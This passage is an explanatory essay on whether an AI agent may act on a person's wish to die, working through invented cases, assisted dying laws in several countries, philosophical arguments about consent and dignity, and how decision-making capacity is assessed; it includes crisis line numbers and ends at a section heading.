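# When a machine may act on a person's wish to die

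## What would it mean for a machine to act on a wish to die?

Assisted dying is the ending of a person's life at their own request, with help that law or medicine regulates. Several countries have allowed some form of it for decades. Deseret News reported that assisted deaths in 2024 numbered 16,499 in Canada (about 5.1 percent of all deaths there), nearly 10,000 in the Netherlands and nearly 4,000 in Belgium. In each case, a human being heard the request, decided whether to accept it and could be held responsible for the result. People now also tell software that they want to die, and some of that software can act as well as talk. It is a newer question whether an artificial agent may ever do what such a person asks, and under what conditions. The answer depends a good deal on what "act" and "wish" mean.

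Anyone reading this who is thinking of ending their life can talk to someone now. In the United States or Canada, they can call or text 988. In the United Kingdom or Ireland, they can call Samaritans on 116 123. Elsewhere, they can contact a local crisis line or the emergency services.

### Anna and Ben

Anna and Ben are invented examples. Anna is 71 and has a terminal illness that has paralysed her. An AI assistant runs her home and medical equipment, and she asks it to help her die. Ben is 24 and has lost his job. He tells a chatbot that he wants to die.

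Anna and Ben each have a stated wish, which is what a person says they want. It may differ from what they would want on reflection and from what others predict they want. A machine that simply obeyed would be showing deference, which means doing what a person asks because they ask it, even when one disagrees about what is good for them. Anna has asked for something to happen, so it is at least clear what deference to her would involve. Ben has told a chatbot how he feels. He may not be asking for anything, or he may be asking for help to go on living.

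Clinicians meet the same ambiguity. Ilora Finlay, a palliative-care physician who sits in the House of Lords, told Deseret News about a patient with recurring chest infections. During each infection the patient said there would not be another, and then recovered. Finlay took this as a plea for help to live through the present illness. She is a critic of assisted dying bills, and one case doesn't show how often this happens, but a machine that took those words at face value would have badly misunderstood this patient.

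### Three acts and the lines between them

Anna's request depends on what she wants the assistant to do. If equipment keeps her alive and she wants it stopped, she is asking for withdrawal of treatment, which means stopping a treatment that keeps a person alive, often because they refuse it. If she wants to end her own life with means or help from another agent, she is asking for assisted suicide. If she asks another agent to end her life, she is asking for voluntary euthanasia. These last two differ in who performs the final act. "Assisted dying" covers both, but not withdrawal of treatment.

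Terms for assisted dying differ from place to place, which can mislead. In Canada, medical assistance in dying (MAID) covers both a clinician ending the patient's life and a clinician supplying the means for the patient to take the last step, according to the Government of Canada's *Medical assistance in dying*. New York's "medical aid in dying" means only assisted suicide. In the Netherlands, the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *The committees* defines "euthanasia" as a physician's ending of a patient's life at the patient's explicit request. By that definition, nothing Anna's assistant did could count as euthanasia, because the assistant is not a physician. The term also excludes palliative sedation, in which doctors keep a dying patient unconscious until the patient dies of natural causes, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Euthanasia, assisted suicide and non-resuscitation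 on request in the Netherlands*.

Philosophers disagree about how much these distinctions matter morally. In *Does Physician-Assisted Suicide Go Far Enough?*, Burkett (2026) imagines a patient, Beatrice, who faces six months of unrelenting suffering. In most of the United States, her doctor may not help her end her life. But if she catches an infection that would kill her within a week, the same doctor may leave it untreated at her request, even if she asks for the same reason. Burkett finds this inconsistent. Jocelyn Downie, a legal scholar who helped shape Canada's policy, likewise told Deseret News that there is "no morally sustainable distinction" between withdrawing life support and ending a life at a competent person's request, since in both cases clinicians act on the request knowing that death will follow.

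Burkett also reports the main reply, from the philosopher Philippa Foot, which is about who is the agent of the harm. If the doctor stands back, the infection kills Beatrice, whereas a doctor who steps in to end her life kills her. This reply is harder to apply to Anna. Her equipment runs only because the assistant runs it, so it is hard to say whether stopping it would be standing back or stepping in. The same question arises when doctors end life support, and the law generally treats that as withdrawing treatment. Nobody has had to decide whether the law should view software the same way.

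A separate set of terms describes whether the person asked to die. A case is voluntary when someone who is able to decide requests death. In a non-voluntary case, the person cannot decide or cannot make a wish known, as in a coma, and others have to go by earlier statements or guess. In an involuntary case, the person could have decided but either refused or never got the chance to answer. This is homicide, and no assisted dying law permits it. A machine could cause an involuntary death by mistake. If an assistant ended Anna's life because it misheard her, mistook a visitor's voice for hers or relied on a request she had since withdrawn, her death would be involuntary, whatever the assistant's designers intended.

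Advance directives are hard to classify under these terms. An advance directive records a person's instructions for a time when they can no longer decide, so the wish is the person's own, but nobody can ask whether it still holds. A voluntary request is also not always valid consent. Consent is valid when the person agreeing has decision-making capacity (roughly, the ability to make this particular choice), is informed and is not pressured. Ben's words are his own, but they may fall far short of valid consent.

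### Where the law permits which act

Laws differ mostly over who may perform the last act and how ill the person must be. Switzerland's law is the oldest, and Reuters' *The legal status of assisted dying in different countries* (2026) dates it to 1942, when the Swiss made assistance lawful if the helper has no selfish motive. New York's law, among the newest, took effect on 5 August 2026 and made New York the 13th state, along with the District of Columbia, to legalise assisted suicide, Newsday reported. Patients there must be adults of sound mind with an illness that doctors expect to kill them within six months, according to ABC7 New York's *New York's medical aid-in-dying law takes effect statewide* (2026), and they must be able to perform the last act themselves. The table covers only a selection of laws. The Nuffield Trust's *Diverging paths*, a neutral review, compares 15 jurisdictions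 in nine countries.

| Place | Assisted suicide | Voluntary euthanasia | Who qualifies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | People with unbearable suffering and no prospect of improvement; minors from 12, with parental permission before 16 | Reuters |
| Belgium | Yes, in practice | Yes | The terminally ill and people with unbearable suffering, including from psychiatric conditions | Reuters |
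| Switzerland | Yes | No | The criminal law looks to the helper's motive, which must not be selfish | Reuters |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Adults with a "grievous and irremediable" condition, for now excluding mental illness alone | Government of Canada |
| Spain | Yes | Yes | People with incurable or debilitating diseases | Reuters |
| New York, 12 other US states and the District of Columbia | Yes | No | In New York, adults of sound mind with six months or less to live | ABC7 New York |

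Withdrawal of treatment has no column because in all of these places a patient with capacity may refuse treatment, even if death follows.

In Canada a clinician could perform the last act for Anna if she met the other criteria, but in New York her paralysis could disqualify her, however short her prognosis. The New York State Assembly's *Medical Aid in Dying Act* (2025), the bill in its original form, requires the patient to perform an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary act" and bars any health care professional "or other person" from doing it in the patient's place. Burkett objects that such a rule makes relief depend on physical ability, which has little to do with how much someone is suffering. A device that moved at Anna's command might be a way round the problem, but the bill's phrase "other person" leaves open whether the device would be her instrument or another agent.

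Ben would not qualify under any of the medical schemes in the table, because losing a job is not a medical condition. The Swiss criminal code is less specific about the person who dies, but according to Deseret News, a doctor there still has to prescribe the lethal drug.

Canada does not allow assisted death for people whose only condition is a mental illness. This exclusion will lapse on 17 March 2027 unless Parliament acts, and Parliament has already postponed that date twice, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026). The bill would make the exclusion permanent. It would also let people with a degenerative condition such as dementia request an assisted death in advance, for a time when they can no longer consent, in provinces that pass their own legislation. Nobody may proceed on the basis of that request if the person shows refusal or resistance "by words, sounds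 or gestures" when the time comes, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada Bill Would Ban MAID for Mental Illness, Allow Advance Requests* (2026). MPs sent the bill to committee in November by 225 votes to 89, as reported in The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026), but it still has to pass both houses.

In England and Wales, by contrast, assisting a suicide is still a crime. Lauren Edwards, a Labour MP, introduced the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill on 17 June 2026, according to Bone (2026), in *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*. It would have let adults with less than six months to live apply for an assisted death, subject to approval by two doctors and an expert panel. The Commons rejected it at second reading on 11 September by 286 votes to 270. The result surprised many people because MPs had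 passed an almost identical bill by 23 votes in 2025, which then ran out of time in the House of Lords. Opponents feared that vulnerable people would come under pressure, according to the Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England* (2026), and some doubted the six-month test. Zubir Ahmed, an MP and surgeon, told the House that on such forecasts "I am as often wrong as I am right." Edwards expects Parliament to return to the subject, as does Mullock (2026), in *Assisted dying's journey through Parliament comes to a halt*. The Institute for Government's *The public must be properly engaged before assisted dying legislation returns* (2026) argues that a private member's bill is inadequate for such legislation.

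### Five parts a machine could play

A machine could provide information, judge whether a request is valid, predict what a person would wish, make a recommendation, or carry out the act. People tend to call all of these "AI-assisted dying" without distinguishing them. Jones, in *Why dying can't be left to machines alone*, uses the phrase for a spectrum of involvement, most of it still theoretical.

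Chatbots already inform people, answering questions about diagnoses, palliative care and the law for anyone who asks. The original New York bill required a doctor to explain to the patient the prognosis, the alternatives and the freedom to change their mind, and a chatbot could explain much of that to Anna. But informing can also be dangerous, because the wrong information on the wrong night could help Ben kill himself.

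Wherever a medical scheme exists, clinicians judge whether a request is valid. A Dutch physician must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, as the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *Euthanasia in the Netherlands* explains. New York added a mandatory mental health evaluation before its governor signed the law, and doctors there must record every oral request on audio or video, according to the New York State Bar Association. Using AI to assess eligibility remains a proposal, though software could conceivably analyse such recordings. Chatbots already make a cruder judgement, because any chatbot that replies to Ben has in effect treated his message as an emergency, a figure of speech or a request, whether or not anyone designed it to make that choice.

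A preference predictor is a statistical or AI system that estimates what a patient who can no longer decide would choose. Researchers have built and tested early versions. They fit most naturally into decisions about continuing or withdrawing treatment, where somebody has to choose for the patient. Assisted dying laws leave much less room for them. Dutch patients must make the request themselves, and the original New York bill ruled out requests made by a health care agent or through an advance directive. An estimate of what Anna would have said is even further from her own request than a request made in either of those ways.

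Recommending goes beyond informing because the machine favours one option. Doctors already use software that suggests treatments, but software that suggested death would be different. Jones worries that patients who cannot follow the reasoning behind a recommendation cannot give properly informed consent to it, and that a health system short of money might steer disabled, elderly or poor people towards the cheaper course. Neither worry can be tested yet, because there is no record of such software being used. The worry about consent applies to any opaque advice, and the worry about money is as much about the people who would buy and configure the system as about the software.

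Finally, a machine could carry out the act itself. Jones writes that no jurisdiction lets an autonomous AI system perform assisted dying, and that prototypes such as the Sarco capsule remain outside mainstream medicine. Jones, a theologian, supports assisted dying for competent people, subject to safeguards, but holds that full machine autonomy crosses a moral boundary because death is irreversible and nobody can hold a machine to account. Withdrawal of treatment complicates the question, because an assistant like Anna's would be able to carry it out as soon as someone connected it to her equipment, and would lack only permission.

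One system could also play several of these roles in a single conversation, but existing safeguards depend on dividing them among different people. In Canada, two practitioners assess each request. They must be independent of each other and of the patient, and neither may knowingly benefit from the death. An independent witness also signs the written request. The original New York bill barred relatives, heirs and staff of the patient's care facility from acting as witnesses. If Anna's assistant explained her options, judged her request and then carried it out, nobody else would be in a position to catch its errors. A second copy of the same model would not help much as an assessor, because it would probably make the same errors.

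## Does a person's consent make it permissible to end their life?

Even if the safeguards worked perfectly and everyone knew that Anna's consent was valid, that would not settle whether anyone may act on it. Philosophers who agree on all the facts of a case like hers still disagree about this.

### What consent changes

Consent releases other people from duties they owe to the person who consents. Lawyers express this in an old maxim, "to one who consents, no wrong is done." Anna has a claim that others not cut into her body, so a surgeon who operates without her agreement wrongs her. If she agrees, she waives that claim for this surgeon and this operation, and she can later withdraw the waiver.

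The philosopher Frances Kamm argues in *A Right to Choose Death?* (1997) that the right to life protects a patient's option to live or die and doesn't impose a duty to live. A patient who decides to die waives the right, which releases others, or perhaps one particular person, from the duty not to kill that patient.

Anna's waiver removes only the objection that ending her life would wrong her. If the act would also wrong her children or break a doctor's professional commitments, those objections stand. The waiver also doesn't give anyone a reason to act. A man who tells his neighbour to help himself to the apples in the garden hasn't given him a reason to eat them, let alone a duty to. So Anna's "you may" differs from "please do", which offers a reason, and from "you must", which she could say only to someone who already owed her the act.

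Some rights can't be waived. In many countries, for example, children have a right to schooling but must also attend. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg asked whether the right to life is like this. He distinguished waiving a right, which means not insisting on it on some occasion, from giving it up for good. Nobody can give up an inalienable right for good, but its holder may still be free to waive it. So the claim that the right to life is inalienable doesn't settle Anna's case, although a waiver that ends in death is as final as giving up the right would be.

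### The case from autonomy

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for leaving such choices to the person. He held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not merely for the adult's own good. He thought that people usually know their own interests best, and that choosing one's own way of life is part of living well.

Mill allowed an exception. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn the person and let them choose, unless they are a child, delirious or too agitated to reflect. Anna may be like someone who knows the state of the bridge. Ben, who has just lost his job, may be too agitated to reflect.

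Feinberg developed this exception in *Harm to Self* (1986). He accepted soft paternalism, which overrides a choice that is not truly voluntary, as when the bystander grabs the man at the bridge. He rejected hard paternalism, which overrides a voluntary choice because someone else thinks it bad for the chooser. He demanded stronger proof of voluntariness as the stakes rose. He also extended the argument to helpers, so if Anna's choice is voluntary and her doctor is willing, a law that stops the doctor for Anna's own good also overrides her choice.

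Feinberg's principle doesn't mention illness, so it would protect Ben as much as Anna if his wish to die were truly voluntary. Feinberg could reply that such a choice should be presumed involuntary until shown otherwise, but that would only make the case rare and wouldn't change the principle. Mill, by contrast, would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because that uses freedom to abolish freedom. Opponents of assisted dying say that choosing death does the same. Defenders answer that slavery is different because a slave goes on living under someone else's will.

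The best-known modern statement of the autonomy case comes from Dworkin, Nagel and colleagues (1996), in *The Philosopher's Brief*, which they submitted to the US Supreme Court in two cases about state bans on assisted suicide. Ronald Dworkin and Thomas Nagel wrote with Robert Nozick, John Rawls, Thomas Scanlon and Judith Jarvis Thomson, who disagreed with one another about much else in politics. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

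1. In a free society, people make the most personal and momentous decisions, such as those about faith, marriage and having children, from their own convictions.
2. How and when to die is a decision of this kind. Some patients fight for every day and others think that living on, in the only way left to them, would disfigure their lives. Neither attitude is irrational.
3. A state that bans all assistance imposes one contested view of life's value on people who reject it.
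4. A state may guard against requests that are uninformed, pressured or unstable, and may err on the side of caution, but the chance of error doesn't justify refusing everybody.
5. So a state may not forbid a willing doctor to help a competent, terminally ill patient whose decision is informed, stable and free.

The six philosophers supported the second premise partly with an earlier case, *Cruzan* (1990), which implied that competent patients may refuse life-sustaining treatment. The states replied that this right protects people only from unwanted invasions of the body. The philosophers answered that states may compel blood tests and vaccinations, so the right must instead protect a person's authority over a momentous choice. They also had to argue that ending treatment is morally no different from assisting a suicide when the patient wants to die. Many people who accept the rest of the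 argument reject this claim.

The argument depends heavily on its fourth premise. A patient on life support can be depressed, misdiagnosed or under pressure from relatives, and states deal with those risks by regulating the withdrawal of treatment. Dworkin and colleagues saw no reason to treat assisted suicide differently. They added that a ban guarantees the opposite mistake by forcing competent people to live on in conditions they find intolerable.

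It is fair to object that wrongly helping someone die is worse than wrongly refusing, because a person who is refused can ask again. That chance is worth little to a patient with a few bad weeks left but a great deal to someone with decades ahead, and the philosophers left room for this difference. They wrote that a state might refuse to help people who are not terminally ill on the ground that most would later be grateful. That reasoning would apply to Ben, but it raises a problem of consistency, because their first three premises apply to any competent adult. The philosopher Felicia Ackerman argued that assistance must be permissible for all competent adults or for none.

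In 1997 the Court ruled unanimously against the patients. Ronald Dworkin pointed out in The New York Review of Books that five of the six justices who wrote opinions had not rejected the right in principle. Even if the patients had won, the ruling would have settled only what a state may forbid. The six philosophers had said explicitly that they were not asking the Court to decide when hastening death is ethical, and a person can have a right to do something wrong.

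### Whether Anna's life is hers to waive

Immanuel Kant thought suicide was wrong in this way. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argues that someone who kills himself to escape misery uses a rational being (himself) merely as a means to a tolerable condition. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he calls suicide a violation of a duty to oneself. Kant saw that this sounds odd, because a person could apparently release himself from a duty he owes to himself. He answered, in outline, that the duty is owed to the humanity in one's own person, which one has no authority to dispose of. If he is right, a prohibition that Anna has no power to lift will remain even if she waives her claim against her doctor.

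Velleman (1999), in *A Right of Self-Termination?*, defends a modern version. He distinguishes what is good *for* a person from the value *in* a person. Others should usually defer to Anna about her own good, including whether her life is still worth living to her. But her good matters only because she matters, much as a means matters only because of its end. Velleman concludes that nobody can weigh her worth as a person against the relief death would bring her. Ending her life because it is no longer worth living to her would trade a being with dignity for a mere benefit, which he compares to selling oneself into slavery.

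Kamm had already suggested a reply, that when pain takes over a whole life, one could "decline the honor of being a person". Velleman answers that people can decline an honour because it is a benefit, but dignity is not a benefit. He accepts that death may still be justified in Kamm's example, for a different reason. In his view, pain that leaves a person unable to pursue anything except relief has already destroyed the rational agency that gives them dignity. Respect can then call for ending the person's life, just as an honour guard will destroy a tattered flag out of respect for it.

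Anna's consent is most reliable while she is lucid, when, on Velleman's view, it doesn't justify her death. Her death may be justified once suffering has broken down her agency, but by then her consent is much less reliable. Velleman accepts this awkward consequence and describes such patients as in the "twilight" of their autonomy.

His argument shows that anyone who cares about Anna's relief must first think that Anna matters, but not that taking her seriously means refusing her. Kamm and the six philosophers can accept that people have dignity and still hold that respecting a rational being consists largely in letting her govern her own life, including its end. The disagreement is over whether dignity limits a person's choices about herself or gives those choices their authority, and the comparison with means and ends is compatible with either view.

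### The second person

Daniel Callahan, co-founder of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, argued that euthanasia is not an exercise of self-determination, because it takes two people and a society willing to approve (*When Self-Determination Runs Amok*, 1992). His later paper *Reason, Self-determination, and Physician-Assisted Suicide* (2002) summarizes the demand for assisted suicide as "Give me liberty and, if I want it, give me death." On Callahan's view, Anna's authority over her own life can't by itself give a doctor the right to take it. He noted in the 1992 essay that societies have refused to let adults kill each other in duels or enslave each other, even when both freely consent. He added that if self-determination were what justified euthanasia, it would be hard to see why a person should have to be suffering to qualify.

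Part of this objection fails if consent is a waiver. Anna then releases her doctor from a duty owed to her, rather than giving the doctor a power over life and death. She does the same when she agrees to surgery, and we don't think the surgeon needs a further right to cut. But Callahan is correct that the doctor still needs a reason of their own. Anna's consent isn't such a reason, so the case for helping her must rest on something else, usually her suffering.

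### How an option can harm the person who has it

Duelling also appears in a different argument, in Velleman's *Against the Right to Die*, first published in 1992. Velleman argues that giving patients the option to die could harm them even if they never erred about whether death would be good for them.

He builds on work by the economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher Gerald Dworkin. A night cashier is better off unable to open the shop's safe, because being able to open it makes the cashier a target for robbers. During a robbery, opening the safe may be the best thing to do, but the cashier can still wish that the option had never existed. A dinner invitation is a milder example. Once invited, a guest can stay away only by refusing, which may be worse than going.

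Velleman thinks the offer of assisted death turns a patient's continued existence into something they may have to justify. Most people stay alive by default, and nobody asks them for reasons. Once a patient has the option of dying, others can see staying alive as the patient's choice and may expect reasons for it. Those reasons may be hard to give in a culture that prizes independence, especially to relatives who are paying for the care or providing it. Even if the relatives say nothing, the patient will guess what they are thinking. A patient who would have been happiest without the option may then rationally decide that dying is better than being thought unreasonable by the people who make life worth living. Laws against duelling remove a similar pressure, since a man who can't lawfully duel loses no honour by declining. Asking patients whether they would like the option doesn't avoid the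 problem, because the question is itself a kind of offer.

Velleman denies that this is paternalism. He wants to withhold an offer because the offer itself does harm, whereas a paternalist withholds a choice because the person might choose badly.

The argument has limits, which Velleman partly concedes. The right to refuse treatment puts the same pressure on some patients, and he accepts this because people have a right not to be treated against their will. He writes that if people also had a moral right to end their lives, he wouldn't entertain the argument against protecting it. His argument therefore depends on his Kantian claim that they have no such right. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2009) adds that the pressure exists only because most people don't share Velleman's respect for dependent lives. If they did, patients would have nothing to justify. This suggests changing people's attitudes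 as another remedy, but it doesn't refute Velleman, since he is writing about the culture patients live in.

Other patients suffer from not having the option. A BMJ blog post quotes a woman named Reid, who has only limited movement in her hands and has the option of an assisted death in Switzerland, as saying "Knowing that I have a choice is a huge comfort to me". She says it sustains her on days when she looks too far ahead. It is an empirical question how many patients are like Reid and how many are like the patient Velleman describes. Dworkin and colleagues also dispute that family opinion necessarily spoils a choice. They argue that dying people are entitled to hear what others think and to be moved by it, and that a criminal ban is itself the most serious pressure.

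Velleman doesn't rule out helping patients die, but he thinks society should at most permit health professionals to offer euthanasia or grant requests for it, and never require them to. Whether the offer would harm a patient depends on that patient's relationships and fears, which he doubts any general rule could capture. This counts against an assistant that lists assisted death among Anna's options whenever she meets certain criteria, because listing it is already an offer.

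### Can a request and suffering justify it together?

Most defenders of assisted dying require both an autonomous request and a condition, typically serious suffering, that would make death a benefit. Most of the laws described earlier include both requirements.

Keown holds in *Voluntary Euthanasia & Physician-assisted Suicide* that all patients have lives worth living, but his main objection to the combined view is a dilemma that doesn't depend on that claim. He set it out in *Euthanasia, Ethics and Public Policy* (2002). If Anna's request justifies ending her life, her suffering is irrelevant and any competent adult who asks should qualify. If her suffering justifies it, because death would benefit her, her request is irrelevant and people who suffer as much but can't ask should receive the same benefit. Keown imagines identical twins with the same painful terminal illness. One is competent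 and asks for death for both of them, while the other can't make any decisions. If the doctor agrees that death would benefit the twin who asks, Keown sees no reason to deny his brother the same benefit.

Lillehammer (2002), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Logical Slippery Slope Argument*, replied that this argument rests on a logical confusion or a misunderstanding of autonomy. The dilemma works only if the request and the benefit are each assumed to be enough on their own. Someone who thinks both are necessary can consistently help the twin who asks and decline to end his brother's life. Requiring one doesn't make the other redundant, just as a cheque can need two signatures.

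Keown (2022), in *The Logical Link Between Voluntary and Non-Voluntary Euthanasia*, objects that Lillehammer doesn't say why consent and benefit are both necessary. He makes the same complaint about Gerald Dworkin, who compared euthanasia to destroying a painting, which might be acceptable only if the owner agrees and the painting is not a great work of art. Keown answers that destroying a painting does its owner no good, whereas euthanasia is supposed to benefit the patient. He points out that people often act without consent when doing so benefits someone. For example, a passer-by may knock down an absent neighbour's burning shed to save the house, and surgeons operate on unconscious patients to save their lives.

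Lillehammer's reply answers the charge of inconsistency. Keown is right to ask for a reason, but the account of consent as a waiver can provide one. On that account, suffering gives the doctor a reason to end a life, and the request removes the patient's claim against being killed. The silent twin has never waived that claim. The account also deals with the other half of the dilemma, because a valid request from Ben would waive his claim without giving anyone a good enough reason to help him die.

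The shed and the surgery are harder to answer, because nobody has waived anything in those cases either, and the benefit is still enough. A defender has to explain why death is different. One explanation is that nearly everyone wants their house or their life saved, while people disagree profoundly about whether death would benefit them. Another is that the neighbour and the surgical patient can complain afterwards. Daskal (2018) offers a version of the first explanation in *Support for Voluntary Euthanasia with No Logical Slippery Slope to Non-Voluntary Euthanasia*, on which a request is strong evidence of what is best for the person who makes it, and without one a doctor may never have enough evidence that death would be a benefit. Daskal also suggests that a doctor need only judge that the request falls within the bounds of appropriate deference, and needn't agree that the patient would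 be better off dead. Keown thinks this reintroduces the doctor's view of the patient's welfare, since something has to set those bounds.

Keown can also stipulate that the silent twin would have had no objection. With most of the uncertainty removed, the defender must hold either that no one may kill without an actual waiver, however clear the benefit, or that ending the silent twin's life is sometimes permissible too. Several prominent defenders of voluntary euthanasia, including Jonathan Glover and Margaret Battin, accept non-voluntary euthanasia in some cases. So Lillehammer shows that a person can stop at voluntary euthanasia without contradiction, but not that everyone who supports it has a good reason to stop there.

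In *Is there a logical slippery slope from voluntary to non-voluntary euthanasia?*, David Albert Jones (2011) tries to defend Keown's conclusion with a simpler argument. If euthanasia requires both a request and a benefit, then death can be a benefit, and doctors must be able to judge whether it would benefit patients who can't ask for it. This is valid, but it doesn't show that the benefit alone would make killing them permissible, and Lillehammer denies that it would. Jones also concedes that the two halves of Keown's dilemma start from incompatible premises, so a society can't be logically committed to both outcomes.

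Societies that legalise voluntary euthanasia can still go on to allow it without a request, even if logic doesn't require them to. Keown points out that Dutch appeal courts in 1996 declared it lawful for doctors to end the lives of certain severely disabled, suffering newborns, who couldn't ask to die. John Griffiths, a defender of Dutch euthanasia law, acknowledged that the earlier legalisation had influenced this change and that one might speak of a "normative slippery slope". However, Impact Ethics' *The Logical Slippery Slope Is Neither Slippery nor Logical* (2014) notes that people who decide for incapacitated patients must first follow the patient's own earlier wishes and values, and that legalising voluntary euthanasia wouldn't change this. The Dutch rulings show that concern about suffering can lead courts to drop the requirement of a request in at least one legal system, but not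 that this must happen elsewhere.

Another way out of the dilemma is to drop one of the conditions. *The Case for an Autonomy-Centred View of Physician-Assisted Death* (2020) defends autonomy alone, arguing that a separate welfare condition either adds nothing once autonomy is properly understood or wrongly excludes people who are simply tired of life. This accepts the half of Keown's dilemma that most legislators want to avoid. *Beneficence cannot justify voluntary euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide* (2024) raises the question of how death can benefit someone who no longer exists. The usual answer is to compare whole lives, since a shorter life with less agony can be better for a person than a longer one.

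### What Anna could ask of any agent

Anna's position is strongest if she is refusing treatment. She is then withdrawing her consent to what others are doing to her body, so she doesn't need to waive any right. The six philosophers say that patients can in principle compel the removal of life support, and Velleman agrees that people are entitled to refuse treatment. If her refusal is valid, whoever is running the equipment has a duty to stop and wrongs her by continuing, even if they run it through software.

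The views differ when she asks for help to die. For Mill and Feinberg, her valid consent means that a willing helper does not wrong her, and others may not stop the helper for her own good. Her consent permits the helper to act but does not oblige anyone to help. The six philosophers likewise claim only a right to be helped by a willing doctor. "Willing" suggests someone who could have said no, which does not naturally describe an assistant built to comply with every request.

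On the combined view, it is also permissible to end Anna's life, provided that her suffering is serious enough. Battin goes further and argues that a strong wish to die and unrelievable suffering can together oblige a physician to help. But she bases this partly on the physician's role, since relieving suffering is central to the job. An assistant that runs Anna's home has no such role unless people give it one.

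While Anna is lucid and wants to die because her life is no longer worth living to her, Velleman's Kantian argument prohibits helpers of any kind from assisting her, since he holds that assisting an impermissible act is itself impermissible. His argument about options is less strict, and would permit a sensitive caregiver to respond to her but not require it.

Callahan's objection would rule out any second agent. It might not apply to a device that decided nothing and did only what Anna directed, since the device would arguably be her instrument and she would be acting alone. The more the assistant judged for itself whether to go ahead, the more it would resemble the second party he had in mind. Anna's consent also might not cover the assistant, since on Kamm's account a patient can release one particular person from the duty not to kill. If Anna has consented to her doctor's help, it doesn't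 follow that software may act in the doctor's place.

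## When is a stated wish valid, and can a machine tell?

Every argument for letting someone help Anna die assumes that her consent is valid. A doctor usually checks this now, but at least one campaigner wants software to do it. The check covers whether she has decision-making capacity, is informed and is free from pressure. Many assisted dying laws also call for some sign that the wish will last.

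### Four abilities

The standard account of capacity, by the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso, divides it into four abilities. *Assessment of decisional capacity* (Kupsch, Gather and colleagues, 2025) lists them as understanding, appreciation, reasoning and evidencing a choice.

Understanding means grasping the information that bears on the decision. Anna shows it if she can explain in her own words how her illness will progress and what palliative care could do for her. Appreciation means applying that information to oneself. A patient who understands a prognosis but believes the doctors have mixed up the scans does not appreciate it. Reasoning means weighing the options and their consequences consistently. The last ability is to make a choice and communicate it, which may be the hardest for Anna. If she can speak only through her assistant, and it completes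 her sentences, it may be unclear how much of the request is hers.

A person has or lacks capacity for a particular decision at a particular time, so someone who can't manage their investments may still be able to decide about treatment. The decision doesn't have to be wise. MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence*, warn clinicians not to mistake disagreement with the care team for incapacity, and add that a patient who refuses to cooperate with the assessment doesn't necessarily lack capacity.

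Ben probably understands what death is, but he may still fail on appreciation. If he is certain that he will never work again, he has drawn a false conclusion about the next forty years from a fact about last week. He could also reason consistently from that belief, so an assessor who checked only his facts and logic might pass him. This is one reason some critics, as Kupsch and colleagues report, find the four abilities too cognitive and want assessors to consider emotions, values and social circumstances as well.

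For ordinary medical treatment, doctors presume that an adult has capacity and assess it formally only when they have a reason for doubt. For assisted suicide, the person often has to show capacity before anyone will help. The defeated bill for England and Wales referred directly to the Mental Capacity Act, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Assisted dying / assisted suicide*. That Act, the general statute on capacity there, presumes that adults have capacity.

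### Information, pressure and time

A person can have all four abilities and still not give valid consent. If nobody has told Anna that doctors could relieve her worst symptom, she may reason flawlessly without knowing all her options. According to *The role of the ethics expert in Spanish legislation on euthanasia*, Spain's law requires an autonomous decision based on adequate information from the healthcare team, and assessors also consider whether the request fits the person's values.

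Pressure is harder to detect. In *"Assisted dying" and the psychiatric reality of death*, Wilson Jones (2026) points out that it may come from a relative, but equally from money worries, fear of dependency or the belief that one has become a burden. She is a psychiatrist who has worked with seriously ill patients for over three decades, and she criticised the English bill. In her experience, coercion tends to come out once a patient knows and trusts a clinician. This counts against any single-session assessment, whether by a doctor or a program.

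Anna's assistant hears her every day and might notice a change that a visiting doctor would miss, such as her asking about death only after her son's visits. But if her son installed the assistant and controls its settings, he is also the person best placed to influence what it notices.

A person's wishes can also change over time. Someone can have capacity on both Monday and Friday and want different things, and the change doesn't show that either decision was invalid. Lawmakers use waiting periods to screen out wishes that pass. Oregon's law in 2008 required two oral requests at least 15 days apart, plus a written one. Whether 15 days is long enough depends on how wishes to die change over time.

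### How much proof a grave choice needs

Many clinicians and ethicists think that the standard of capacity should rise with the stakes. On this "sliding scale", a patient has to show very little capacity to accept a vaccination, more to refuse an operation and a great deal to choose death. According to *Assessment of decision-making capacity in patients requesting assisted suicide*, some people want an especially high standard for assisted suicide because the decision is irreversible and because doctors don't usually take part in deliberately ending a life.

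The scale can mean that graver choices require more ability, or that they require more certainty about the same ability. In the second case, the standard stays the same and only the checking increases, as when a mechanic checks the bolts on an aircraft more often than those on a bicycle.

The version that demands more ability has the odd result that Anna could have capacity to accept life support but lack it to refuse, although she would be answering the same question with the same facts and the same mental abilities. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock accepted this result in *Deciding for Others* (1989), arguing that a capacity standard has to balance self-determination against protection from harm. Critics reply that protection should not be part of a judgement about what someone is able to do.

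A more practical objection is that an assessor who dislikes a choice can always ask for more proof. *Evaluation of Competence to Consent to Assisted Suicide* (2000), which surveyed US forensic psychiatrists, provides some evidence that this happens. In the survey, 78 percent recommended a very stringent standard, and those with ethical objections to assisted suicide wanted a higher threshold and more extensive review than their colleagues did. Some critics of assisted suicide even suggest that the request itself indicates a lack of capacity. If they were right, nobody could ever qualify, so the assessment would be pointless and would amount to hard paternalism under the name of soft paternalism.

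The version that demands more certainty survives this objection better. Nobody can undo a mistaken approval, whether or not death is bad for the person, so an assessor can support assisted dying and still want to be very sure before approving a request. A fair test of an assessor's motives is whether they demand the same certainty before a patient refuses life support, since that also leads to death. An assessor who is stricter about assisted suicide may have good moral reasons for treating the two acts differently, but those reasons aren't evidence about the patient's mind.

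### How much the wish changes

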